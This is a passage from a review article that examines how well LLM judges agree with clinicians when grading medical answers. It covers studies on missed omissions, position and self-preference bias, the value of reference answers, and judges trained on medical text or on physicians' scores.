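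The judges don't all err in the same direction either. The jury in Johannesburg was too strict about diagnoses, while all four of Afrasyab's judges were more lenient about missing information than the stricter clinician. A single model's leniency can also vary between tasks. Buckley and colleagues compared GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on five clinical tasks. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three on one set of published diagnostic cases, but on another set its scores averaged 59%, compared with the physicians' 74%. Gemini matched the physicians on the second set and gave lower scores than they did on the first.

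A correction for harshness or leniency may therefore not work on a new task. Adding 15 points to GPT-5's scores would make their average match the physicians' on the second set of cases, but would probably make them too high on the first.

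## Which clinical distinctions do judges miss?

LLM judges are particularly poor at assessing what an answer leaves out. They often miss serious omissions or treat them as no worse than trivial ones, and they flag gaps that clinicians consider unimportant. Overall agreement can hide this weakness, because a judge and a clinician may both label an answer incomplete for different reasons.

### Serious and trivial omissions

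*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell complete answers to patients' questions from incomplete ones. In the first dataset, MedExpert, clinicians listed the omissions in 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and graded each as mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening. An answer counted as incomplete if it had an omission graded moderate or worse, as 34% did. In the second dataset, 1,281 HealthBench conversations, an answer counted as incomplete if it met fewer than three quarters of the physicians' criteria for that question. GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each answer met, so physicians only partly determined these labels.

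The judges were GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra biomedical training. Each used three rubrics: a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale for potential harm, and a checklist specific to the question.

DeLucia and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the judges separated incomplete answers from complete ones. The AUC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer worse than a randomly chosen complete one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The judges scored 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench, excluding a circular test in which judge and reference applied the same checklist.

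Judges this weak can't save clinicians much time. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to review 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

More detailed rubrics and worked examples mostly made the judges flag more answers, without making them better at choosing which to flag. With a checklist, GPT-5 Mini caught practically every incomplete answer in MedExpert, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete. Incomplete answers also make up 34% of the dataset, so it must have flagged nearly everything.

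Llama's AUC on HealthBench rose from 0.53 with the three-point scale to 0.65 with the five-point scale, so DeLucia and colleagues' conclusion that the AUC stayed flat throughout has at least one exception. But on MedExpert, no rubric or set of examples raised any judge's AUC above 0.56.

Judges and clinicians often gave different reasons for the same verdict. One answer about lifting weights during pregnancy got 50% for completeness from the clinician and 60% from the judge, so both rated it incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge marked the answer down for omitting advice on when to stop exercising and seek care, for example after painful contractions, and on conditions that make weightlifting unsafe, such as preeclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy). If a developer revised the answer using the judge's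 feedback, it would contain more warnings but still not the one the clinician asked for.

The judge's points aren't trivial, and another clinician might have raised them. The example is therefore evidence that the judge and the clinician had different reasons, but it is weaker evidence that the judge's reasons were wrong.

To see how common this was, DeLucia and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini compare the judge's and clinician's reasons for 8,725 shared verdicts of "incomplete". It classified the judge's reason as matching the clinician's main concern in 24.6% of them, partly overlapping with it in 45.2%, and entirely different in 30.2%. DeLucia and colleagues describe most of the shared verdicts as coincidental, which seems too strong when the reasons overlapped at least partly in about 70% of them. The figures also depend on the accuracy of GPT-5 Mini, which was one of the judges under test.

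Many of the disagreements were about how serious an omission was. When a judge flagged an answer that the clinician considered complete, it was because of a gap the clinician thought inessential in 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric. When a judge passed an incomplete answer, it showed no sign of having detected the omission in 49% to 77% of cases. Adding examples to the three-point rubric reduced that share from 77% to 50%, but the share of misses in which the judge noticed the omission and dismissed it as minor rose by 27 percentage points.

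On MedExpert, the judges' scores had roughly the same spread whether an answer's worst omission was mild or life-threatening. Li and colleagues recommend testing medical judges on known errors of varying severity to detect this kind of failure.

### Is completeness just harder to judge?

Clinicians also disagree about completeness, so unreliable reference grades might explain some of these results. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) collected 400 questions that people had posted under YouTube videos about eye conditions, and had a jury of three LLMs grade LLMs' answers to them. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3 each gave a verdict, and Llama 3.3-70B broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology resident independently graded 640 of the answers.

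| Cohen's kappa | Accuracy | Completeness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury and senior ophthalmologist | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Jury and resident | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Senior ophthalmologist and resident | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The two doctors agreed with each other least on completeness, but the jury's agreement with them fell much further. The jury agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less on completeness. Raw agreement between the jury and the senior ophthalmologist fell from 89.5% on accuracy to 73.3% on completeness, while the chance agreement implied by the figures rose only from about 50% to 53%, so the drop isn't a side effect of how kappa corrects for chance.

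The jury's result for accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because the jury compared the answers with reference answers that the same senior ophthalmologist had written. Completeness was also easy to judge, because the jury only had to decide whether an answer addressed every medical question the user had explicitly asked. An answer could omit a warning the user hadn't thought to ask about and still count as complete.

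In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation company Composo largely avoided the problem of an uncertain reference by creating the omissions themselves. They checked notes of medical consultations against transcripts, then made copies with one flaw each, either deleting a known fact or adding or altering a statement. They tested eight versions of a judge, all built on the same GPT model, that read the transcript and graded each note.

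The judges scored the flawed note below the original 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission (counting ties as half). The best version did somewhat better on critical omissions (68%) than on peripheral ones (57%). Combining eight answers from the judge instead of using one added less than 4 points on average. A Gemini judge also did far worse on omissions than on added or altered statements.

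Fox and colleagues think judges miss omissions more often than false statements because a false statement gives them something in the note to check. When a prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, it caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the good ones. The best of the eight ordinary versions caught 8% and wrongly flagged 7%. This may help explain why the Stanford jury did so well on discharge summaries, since a physician had already listed the facts it had to find.

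The listing prompt worked only when the judge was allowed to reason, and the eight ordinary versions did not allow it. Some of their weakness may therefore come from this restriction, and judges that reason at length could do better. Even so, the judge missed nearly two thirds of the omissions with the listing prompt.

Physicians miss omissions too. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients. But they caught factual errors at about the same rate, so unlike the judges, they weren't particularly weak at catching omissions. This comparison is tentative because the physicians' task was different from the judges'.

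### What changes when a judge replaces the experts

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested how many decisions would change if an LLM judge replaced a panel of clinicians. They used four sets of German texts from University Hospital Essen that clinicians had already assessed. The first contained AI-written summaries of medical reports, and the second contained AI-written summaries of nursing records. The third paired human-written discharge summaries with AI-written ones, and the fourth contained AI-written letters to patients explaining a cancer board's recommendations.

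Pakull and colleagues used six open-weight models as judges. For each type of verdict, they chose one that agreed well with the experts and counted how often its verdict differed from the panel's.

| Type of verdict | Judge | Effect of replacing the panel | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for summaries | gpt-oss-120b | 57.2% of scores changed | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Better of two discharge summaries | gpt-oss-120b | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9% to 58.4% |
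| Major or critical errors in letters | Qwen3-235B | 10.2% of errors missed | 5% to 18% |

They chose these judges using the same data, so a judge picked in advance might do worse.

The 57.2% includes one-point changes, which individual experts often make too. On the nursing summaries, most judges' average error was statistically indistinguishable from the human benchmark, but on the report summaries every judge's was worse. The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number. On the report summaries, the share that gpt-oss-120b scored too high for accuracy exceeded the share it scored too low by 64 percentage points. For succinctness, the difference was 96 percentage points. It usually scored thoroughness too low. This fits the results of DeLucia and colleagues, whose judges flagged trivial gaps but missed serious ones.

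When comparing discharge summaries, the judge agreed with the experts less often than it would have by always choosing the human-written one. Across 175 comparisons (35 pairs on five criteria), the experts preferred the human-written summary in 148, preferred the AI-written one in 13 and were tied on 14. The judge preferred the human-written summary in 116 and the AI-written one in 59. Its verdict differed from the experts' in 41.7% of comparisons, while always choosing the human-written summary would have differed in only 15%.

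These totals also imply that the judge chose the human-written summary in at least 7 of the 13 comparisons where the experts preferred the AI-written one. When the experts preferred the human-written summary, the judge chose it about two thirds of the time. Its choices therefore seem to have had little to do with the experts' preferences.

Position bias contributed to the judges' errors. When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the judges reversed their verdicts on 17% to 34% of comparisons, depending on the model. Every judge was less accurate when the human-written summary came second. MedGemma, a medical model, fell from 54% to 30% accuracy, while gpt-oss-120b fell only from 50% to 48%.

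Pakull and colleagues also conclude that every judge favoured AI-written text. Their main evidence is that when swapping the order of the summaries changed a verdict, the new verdict usually favoured the AI-written one, with odds ratios of 2.6 to 13.8. But this direction depends on the starting order, and if the human-written summary was originally shown first, a judge that preferred whichever summary came first would also switch to the AI-written one after the swap.

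gpt-oss-120b chose the AI-written summary much more often than the experts did (34% versus 7%). This could reflect poor judgment rather than a preference for AI writing, since a judge choosing at random would pick the AI-written summary half the time. Either way, a benchmark that used such a judge to compare AI-written and human-written text would make the AI look better than clinicians think it is.

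Qwen3-235B did best at finding errors in the letters but also raised many false alarms. Other combinations of model and prompt caught as few as 13% of major and critical errors.

A majority vote of gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B and Magistral Small brought no measurable improvement. Pakull and colleagues tentatively attribute this to outliers among the votes, but shared errors could also explain it.

All six judges scored the summaries less accurately when their prompts included the written definitions that the hospital had used to train its human raters. Examples of scored texts helped three of the six. No prompt improved all three types of verdict for any model.

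Pakull and colleagues found that judges' scores diverged most from the experts' where the experts agreed most. This finding needs careful interpretation because their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is much stricter when experts are unanimous. It compares two distributions and runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If four experts all give a summary a 4 and the judge gives it a 5, the divergence is 1. If the experts instead give it 3, 3, 4 and 5, the judge's 5 produces a divergence of only 0.55, even though it is further from the experts' median.

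As the experts' agreement rose, the judges' average scoring error fell only slightly. Their choices between discharge summaries became more accurate but remained unreliable. The audit therefore shows that even clear cases were not safe to leave to the judges.

### High agreement on a narrower task

Agreement was much higher on MedQADE, the benchmark of German exam-style questions from Philipp and colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as a typical physician did (a kappa of 0.694 versus 0.709). This doesn't contradict the results on omissions. The judge sees a reference answer, and each MedQADE answer fills one gap in a sentence, usually with a word or a short term, so it is unlikely to be correct but dangerously incomplete.

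Even on this task, where agreement was good, judges treated some models differently from others. Of the five models that both answered the questions and graded the answers, four marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4.4 points less often than those judges did. In five of six comparisons, judges also marked answers from another model in their own family correct more often than judges from other families did, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

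Some of this may be general leniency, because a judge that was too generous to every model would also appear to favour itself by this measure. In the study of missing information, GPT-5.5's apparent favouritism towards its own responses fell from 16 points to about 11 when Afrasyab adjusted for its leniency towards other models. If the MedQADE figures shrink by a similar proportion, the bias could still change a close ranking, such as the physicians', which put Gemini 2.5 Flash only 9 points ahead of GPT-5 Nano.

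Philipp and colleagues searched for the best combination of up to seven judges, but the winning group of five raised agreement (kappa) by only 0.001 over Gemini 3 Flash alone. They chose and tested that group on the same questions.

Seven of the nine judges graded almost every answer, declining at most 0.51% of the time. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, never declined. The judges may have known enough to grade nearly everything, so this doesn't prove that they were overconfident, but a judge that never declines gives physicians no sign of which verdicts to check.

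### Missed dangers and false alarms

On PatientAgentBench, the jury scored clinical safety an average of 0.95 points lower than clinicians did on a five-point scale. Vatanparvar and colleagues call this caution desirable. It is probably better than leniency, but as with the Johannesburg jury, low scores overall don't show that a jury can identify the dangerous cases.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report both missed dangers and false alarms. Their study validated VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Six mental health clinicians from Spring Health, which developed the benchmark, rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians per conversation. GPT-4o then applied the same rubric. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus,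 compared with 0.77 among the clinicians.

Across 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians, the clinicians rated the potential for harm as high 322 times, and GPT-4o under-rated the danger by giving a safer rating in 61 of those cases (19%). Clinicians gave one of the two safer ratings 868 times, and GPT-4o over-rated the danger by giving the high-harm rating in 53 of those cases (6%). The two kinds of disagreement made up similar shares of all comparisons (4.5% and 3.9%) because clinicians gave the high-harm rating far less often than the safer ones.

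Some of these misses reflect disagreement among the clinicians, whose ratings often differed by the full range of the scale. But the judges also missed dangers when there was a clinician consensus. Of 106 consensus ratings of high potential for harm, GPT-5.2 missed 16 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 24. Bentley and colleagues describe this sensitivity as moderate and say the misses could be reduced.

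The direction of GPT-4o's errors also depended on the aspect of safety. It was stricter than the consensus in 10 ratings and more lenient in 4 when judging whether the chatbot guided users to human help. It was more lenient slightly more often than stricter when judging whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it kept within the proper limits of an AI. Clinicians gave a high-harm rating in 27 of 270 ratings (10%) because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a mental health condition, while GPT-4o gave one for that reason in 1 of 90 (about 1%).

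## Why does a judge need medical knowledge?

A medical answer can be fluent, detailed and wrong, and a judge without medical knowledge is unlikely to detect the error. A judge needs three kinds of knowledge. The first is medical facts, such as drug names, normal laboratory values and the usual causes of an infection. The second is clinical reasoning, or working out which of a patient's details matter most and what follows from them. The third is the standards of a specialty, country or panel of graders, such as how precise an answer must be and what a chatbot shouldn't attempt.

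Without medical knowledge, a judge can mistake a correct statement for an invented one. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a patient told his doctor that he took Zestril, and an AI-written note listed lisinopril, the generic name for the same drug. An LLM judge flagged this as a hallucination (an invented statement). The same patient was allergic to penicillin, and the note planned a "non-penicillin regimen" if he tested positive for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers. That plan follows from the allergy, since the standard treatment includes amoxicillin, a penicillin, but the judge flagged it too because the doctor hadn't mentioned it.

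A judge can know what a diagnosis is but lack the medical profession's standard for who should make one. In the VERA-MH study, described earlier, clinicians objected to chatbots diagnosing users, but GPT-4o almost never objected.

Since a judge can have one kind of knowledge and lack another, Bokov and colleagues recommend checking judges against physicians separately on each criterion. They warn that a judge that agrees with physicians about factual completeness may not agree with them about treatment or safety.

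### Grading without a reference answer

Grading a response without a reference answer is much like answering the question. Rejecting the claim that *Streptococcus pneumoniae* is the most likely cause of a patient's pneumonia requires knowing which bacterium is more likely.

Suppose a judge tries the questions that a system got wrong and gets half of them right. On the other half, it gives the same wrong answer as the system 60% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models that were both wrong. If the judge marks every answer that matches its own as correct, it will accept 30% of the system's wrong answers. If it were given the correct answer, it would only have to notice that the system's answer was different.

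*No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea outside medicine, mostly with questions about business, finance, mathematics and reasoning. Human annotators labelled 1,200 LLM responses as correct or incorrect. LLM judges then had to pick the better response from pairs containing one correct and one incorrect response. They judged with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The table gives the judges' agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

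| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, questions it could answer | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it could answer | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

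GPT-4o's own answer was almost as useful as a human's on questions it could answer. On the questions it got wrong, its own answer didn't help, but a human-written one raised its kappa to 0.80. The overall figure of 0.64 doesn't show this difference because GPT-4o could answer most of the questions.

A reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, reached 0.56 with a human-written answer, compared with GPT-4o's 0.47 without one. The intervals around the two figures overlap slightly, so this evidence is only suggestive.

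A reference answer had to be correct to help the judge, but a human didn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues also tried several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Kappa was 0.69 with human-written answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that humans had checked, which isn't a significant difference. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that humans had deliberately made wrong. This suggests that physicians building a medical benchmark could check AI-written answers instead of writing their own, although Krumdick and colleagues caution that a judge may then favour its own responses more.

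The wrong references probably did so much damage because the judges' prompt stated that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o did overrule a wrong reference in rare cases, for example when the reference had mixed up two retirement products.

The benefit of a correct reference may be somewhat overstated. The human annotators graded responses against the same human-written answers, and their guidelines required them to treat those answers as correct even if they spotted an error. A judge given the same answers would therefore agree with the annotators more, even where the answers were wrong.

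### MedThink-Bench and expert reasoning

*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison in medicine. Its benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets. Medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps that lead to each answer. Twelve LLMs answered the questions and explained their reasoning.

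GPT-4o-mini graded the explanations in two ways. With the experts' steps, it scored each explanation by the share of steps the explanation supported. Without them, it estimated how many steps the question needed, then counted how many of those the explanation covered.

| | Medical experts | Judge with experts' steps | Judge without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the lowest-rated model | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
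| Average score of the highest-rated model | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | – | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

Without the steps, the judge rated nearly everything as well reasoned. It also rated Qwen3-32B highest, while the experts and the judge with the steps both preferred MedGemma-27B.

This comparison favours the judge with the steps, because the medical experts graded the explanations by looking for the same steps. Even a judge with perfect medical knowledge would have agreed with the experts less if it had divided the reasoning differently. The gap in correlation therefore reflects both medical knowledge and the use of the same checklist. But a different checklist doesn't easily explain why the judge without the steps scored every model so generously.

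Even when given the experts' steps, a judge has to understand an explanation well enough to see that a step is missing, and some judges were too weak to do this. Zhou and colleagues had ten models grade the same explanations written by Llama 3.3 70B. Seven of them gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, but the three smallest, all Llama models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, gave 0.70 to 0.89.

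Scoring an explanation against a list of steps can miss how much each step matters for treatment. In one published example, a man in hospital after a stroke developed pneumonia, and Llama 3.3 70B gave the cause as *Streptococcus pneumoniae* when the correct answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*. Its explanation scored two out of three because it correctly identified a bacterial infection and hospital-acquired pneumonia, but not the most likely bacterium. The score gives no extra weight to that last step, even though it is the one that affects the choice of antibiotic.

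The explanation also called the patient's white blood cell count of 8,900 "slightly elevated", although that is normal for an adult. None of the three steps covered this mistake, so it didn't lower the score.

Equal weighting may help explain why, across the whole benchmark, MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score but chose the correct answer only 38% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 had a lower reasoning score and was right 69% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is a poor measure of reasoning, since a model can reason well and make a mistake at the end, or reach the right answer through bad reasoning. That is true, but a score that counts steps can also be high when a model gets the most important step wrong.

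### Reasonable inference or invention?

A judge that checks a clinical note against a conversation has the source text, but it still needs clinical reasoning to decide what the text supports. Doctors routinely write down conclusions that nobody said aloud. The patient who took Zestril had burning stomach pain, had taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months and had a father with ulcers. His doctor stopped the ibuprofen, prescribed a drug to protect the stomach and ordered a test for *H. pylori*. The note listed peptic ulcer disease, a reasonable working diagnosis that the doctor never named in the conversation.

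*Beyond Literal Summarization* compared two versions of a judge on AI-written notes from 100 such conversations. The first version was instructed to flag any claim not directly stated in the conversation. The second could accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a trained clinician would draw. It also received relevant entries from medical terminologies and drug references.

| | Share of claims flagged as hallucinations |
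|---|---|
| Literal judge | 35.2% |
| Judge that allowed clinical inference | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

A benchmark that used the literal judge would therefore make the notes look more than three times as unreliable as humans judged them to be. It could also push developers towards systems that copy what the patient said and leave out the diagnosis.

The drop from 35% to 9% doesn't prove that the judge gained medical knowledge. The literal judge may already have been able to identify Zestril as lisinopril and flagged it because of its instructions. The second judge received the new instructions and the reference material together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. It may also have flagged different claims from the humans, even though their averages were similar.

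A judge that allows inference can allow too much of it. The second judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the conversation contains no vital signs. A doctor in the room could have seen that the patient was alert, but an AI system that received only the conversation had to guess. Genovese and colleagues point out that human authors often know things that aren't in the record, which limits how accurate any judge can be.

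The same note also recorded a "15 pack-year history", when the patient had said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, so the record implies a daily amount that he never gave. This matters because doctors use pack-years to decide who should be offered lung cancer screening. A judge that doesn't know the definition would probably treat the two statements as the same.

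The study's evidence that the second judge still catches fabricated details is weaker than it looks, because its two examples, a made-up family history of colorectal cancer and a made-up sulfonamide allergy, are much easier to catch than the pack-years. Neither example appears in the sample note.

### Standards of a profession or a place

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of professional standards. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

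| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

A judge picking at random between two answers would agree half the time. The percentages for GPT-4 are all multiples of four, which suggests 25 verdicts, one per question. In that case, the 95% interval around the 64% runs from about 45% to 80%, and the study is too small to show that GPT-4 did worse than another expert would have.

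Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert would then have changed the result on only one question in each field. The instruction reduced its agreement with the psychologists about which answer was clearer from 70% to 40%. This isn't surprising, because assigning a model a role doesn't give it new knowledge.

GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts often preferred a short one that a client could absorb. One psychologist liked a brief list of symptoms because a longer one might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. Szymanski and colleagues report that GPT-4 often overlooked problems like these. Laypeople agreed with GPT-4 more than the experts did, both in this study and in Chen and colleagues' study of medical summaries.

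A newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had similar trouble with Polish medical exams. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) compared its verdicts with those of six medical experts on whether LLMs' answers to open-ended exam questions were correct. Both the judge and the experts had the official answer as a reference. On 743 answers, Cohen's kappa between them was 0.65.

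The experts accepted 220 of the answers and the judge accepted 270. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the judge accepted about 83 answers that the experts rejected and rejected about 33 that the experts accepted. So roughly three in ten of the answers the judge accepted were wrong according to the experts.

The experts' kappa with one another was much higher, at 0.92. But that figure comes from only 15 control questions per expert, and Lasik and colleagues had removed one expert who disagreed with the rest. The true gap between judge-expert and expert-expert agreement is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

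A senior physician then reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found six recurring patterns. Three were about language. Some answers used nonexistent terms, including mixtures of Polish with English or Latin, and others misused or misspelled real terms. The other three were mistakes in unnecessary extra material, answers less specific than the official one, and answers based on a different but valid reading of the question.

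Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judge relied heavily on overlap with the official answer and often missed errors elsewhere. Suppose the official answer for a severe allergic reaction is "adrenaline", and a system recommends adrenaline at ten times the correct dose. The system's answer matches the official one, but the judge has to know the correct dose to see the danger.

Some of the other disagreements are about standards rather than facts. A multilingual model may accept a half-English term that a Polish physician would reject, and the exam's conventions determine how specific an answer has to be. A judge could learn such rules from clear instructions or examples, but the official answer doesn't contain them. The answers came from fairly small models, with 11 to 30 billion parameters, so the language problems may be less common in stronger systems.

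### Could a competent judge simply answer the question?

Kocaman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* that a model with enough training to evaluate specialized medical work would be more useful doing that work than judging it. They propose that practising doctors compare the answers instead. The study comes from John Snow Labs, which develops medical language models, and the doctors preferred one of its models to GPT-4o, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

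The objection is strongest when the judge has no reference answer, because it then needs nearly the same knowledge as the system it grades. Even then, a good model could be worth using as a judge, for example if a hospital already uses a cheaper or more private system and wants to know how often it is wrong. But someone would first need physicians or known answers to show that the judge is better than the system.

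The objection mostly fails when the judge has a reference answer, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.80 on finance and reasoning questions that it had answered wrongly is direct evidence of this. The judges weren't just matching words. Krumdick and colleagues also tried text-similarity methods that picked whichever response was most similar to the reference. These methods reached a kappa of at most 0.38, while the weakest judge reached 0.50.

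Checking is also fast once the reference exists. In the journal version of the MedThink-Bench study, *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, the judge took 1.4% of the time experts needed to grade the explanations. Experts write the steps only once, and a judge can then use them to grade every new model.

Experts can't write a reference answer for every combination of symptoms, drugs and worries that a chatbot's patients will have, so a judge will sometimes have none to compare with. Li and colleagues describe a partial solution in their review of 134 studies: retrieving guidelines, drug references or parts of the patient's record for the judge. These can supply missing facts, but a guideline on high blood pressure won't settle whether a particular patient's kidney disease matters more, so the judge still has to reason about the case.

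A reference answer also can't replace medical knowledge when it is wrong or out of date. In the Polish study, experts discarded 167 of their 1,200 gradings because the questions were invalid, often because they were poor or outdated. A judge that relied on the official answers would have graded those responses against them, and might have penalized a system for giving the current treatment.

Many clinical questions also have more than one good answer. If the reference recommends surgery and a system recommends a reasonable trial of physiotherapy first, the judge needs enough medical knowledge to recognize that both are acceptable. If an answer agrees with the reference but adds a dangerous dose, the judge has to detect the danger without help from the reference. Asking physicians to write longer references would help with the alternatives and hazards they can foresee, but it would take more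 of their time, which the judge was supposed to save.

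## Does medical training or physician feedback make a better judge?

Developers can try to build medical expertise into a judge instead of giving it an expert's answer to every question. Some train a model on medical text. Others train it on scores physicians have already given, or use those scores to improve its prompt. Training on physicians' scores has worked better so far, but it seems mainly to teach a judge how one group of physicians grades.

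### Training on medical text

Extra medical training did little to improve judges in two studies described earlier. DeLucia and colleagues found that the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B was about as bad as general models at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. In the German audit by Pakull and colleagues, the medical model MedGemma caught as few as 13% of the major and critical errors in letters to patients. The general model Qwen3-235B caught about 90%, though it is much larger and raised many false alarms.

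*LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) compared medical and general judges directly. Four LLMs answered 270 questions from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website, and three medically trained annotators rated each answer. The judges then rated the same answers without seeing a reference answer. The most useful comparison is between Llama 3 70B and OpenBioLLM-70B, because OpenBioLLM is Llama 3 70B with extra medical training. The last column shows the accuracy a judge would get by always giving the annotators' most common label.

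| Accuracy | Llama 3 70B (general) | OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | Med42-8B (medical) | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits scientific consensus | 98% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 96% | 97% | 95% | 79% |
| Missing content | 79% | 89% | 81% | 86% |
| Extent of possible harm | 91% | 57% | 70% | 99% |
| Likelihood of harm | 93% | 57% | 74% | 100% |

OpenBioLLM was more accurate than Llama about missing content (89%) but much less accurate about harm (57%). The annotators considered harm unlikely for every answer, so OpenBioLLM raised false alarms on 43% of them. Its 89% for missing content, which DeLucia and colleagues cite as promising, is only three points higher than a judge would score by never reporting an omission.

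These data can't show whether either judge would catch a dangerous answer, because they contain almost none. On incorrect content, the judges did much better than always choosing the most common label, which is puzzling because the annotators hardly agreed with one another about incorrect content (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). Diekmann and colleagues also report identical figures on all eight qualities for Llama 3 and Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for evaluation. If that is a copying mistake, the Llama figures may be the wrong ones.

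The judges also graded 35 plausible but deliberately false answers written by ChatGPT. They caught all but one, which wrongly linked Kyasanur Forest disease to unpasteurized milk. That mistake is easy to miss because several other infections do spread that way. Medical training made little difference here either, since the general models also caught nearly all the false answers.

MedGemma looks better as a judge in French. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026), a neurovascular physician decided whether 500 LLM-written answers to medical questions meant the same as the reference answers, accepting 150 and rejecting 350. The numbers of accepted answers and the kappas below are calculated from the study's reported precision and recall.

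| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 150) | Wrong answers accepted (of 350) | Accuracy | F1 for right answers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 108 | 99 | 71.8% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 84 | 46 | 77.6% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 35 | 76.2% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 15 | 76.6% | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Belmadani and colleagues ranked MedGemma first because it had the highest F1, which here measures only how well a judge finds the right answers. But MedGemma accepted more than six times as many wrong answers as GPT-5.1, and its accuracy was barely above the 70% that a judge would get by rejecting everything. GPT-5.1 would be better for keeping out wrong medical answers, although it would also reject two thirds of the right ones.

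MedGemma's one advantage was that its performance depended less on which model wrote the answer. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on answers from other Qwen models. However, MedGemma's results can't be attributed to medical training, because Gemma 3 27B, the general model it was built on, wasn't among the judges. Another limitation is that a single physician labeled the answers, and a second clinician checked only 10 of them.

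Large general models have probably learned most of the facts these tasks require. Training on more medical text may add little, and it doesn't teach a judge how serious an omission has to be before a physician marks an answer down.

### How PrecepTron learned from physicians' scores

Buckley and colleagues trained a judge called PrecepTron on physicians' scores instead of medical text. They started with Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight model, and took the scores from GRAND-ROUNDS, a dataset that they assembled from seven studies. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The experiments used five tasks:

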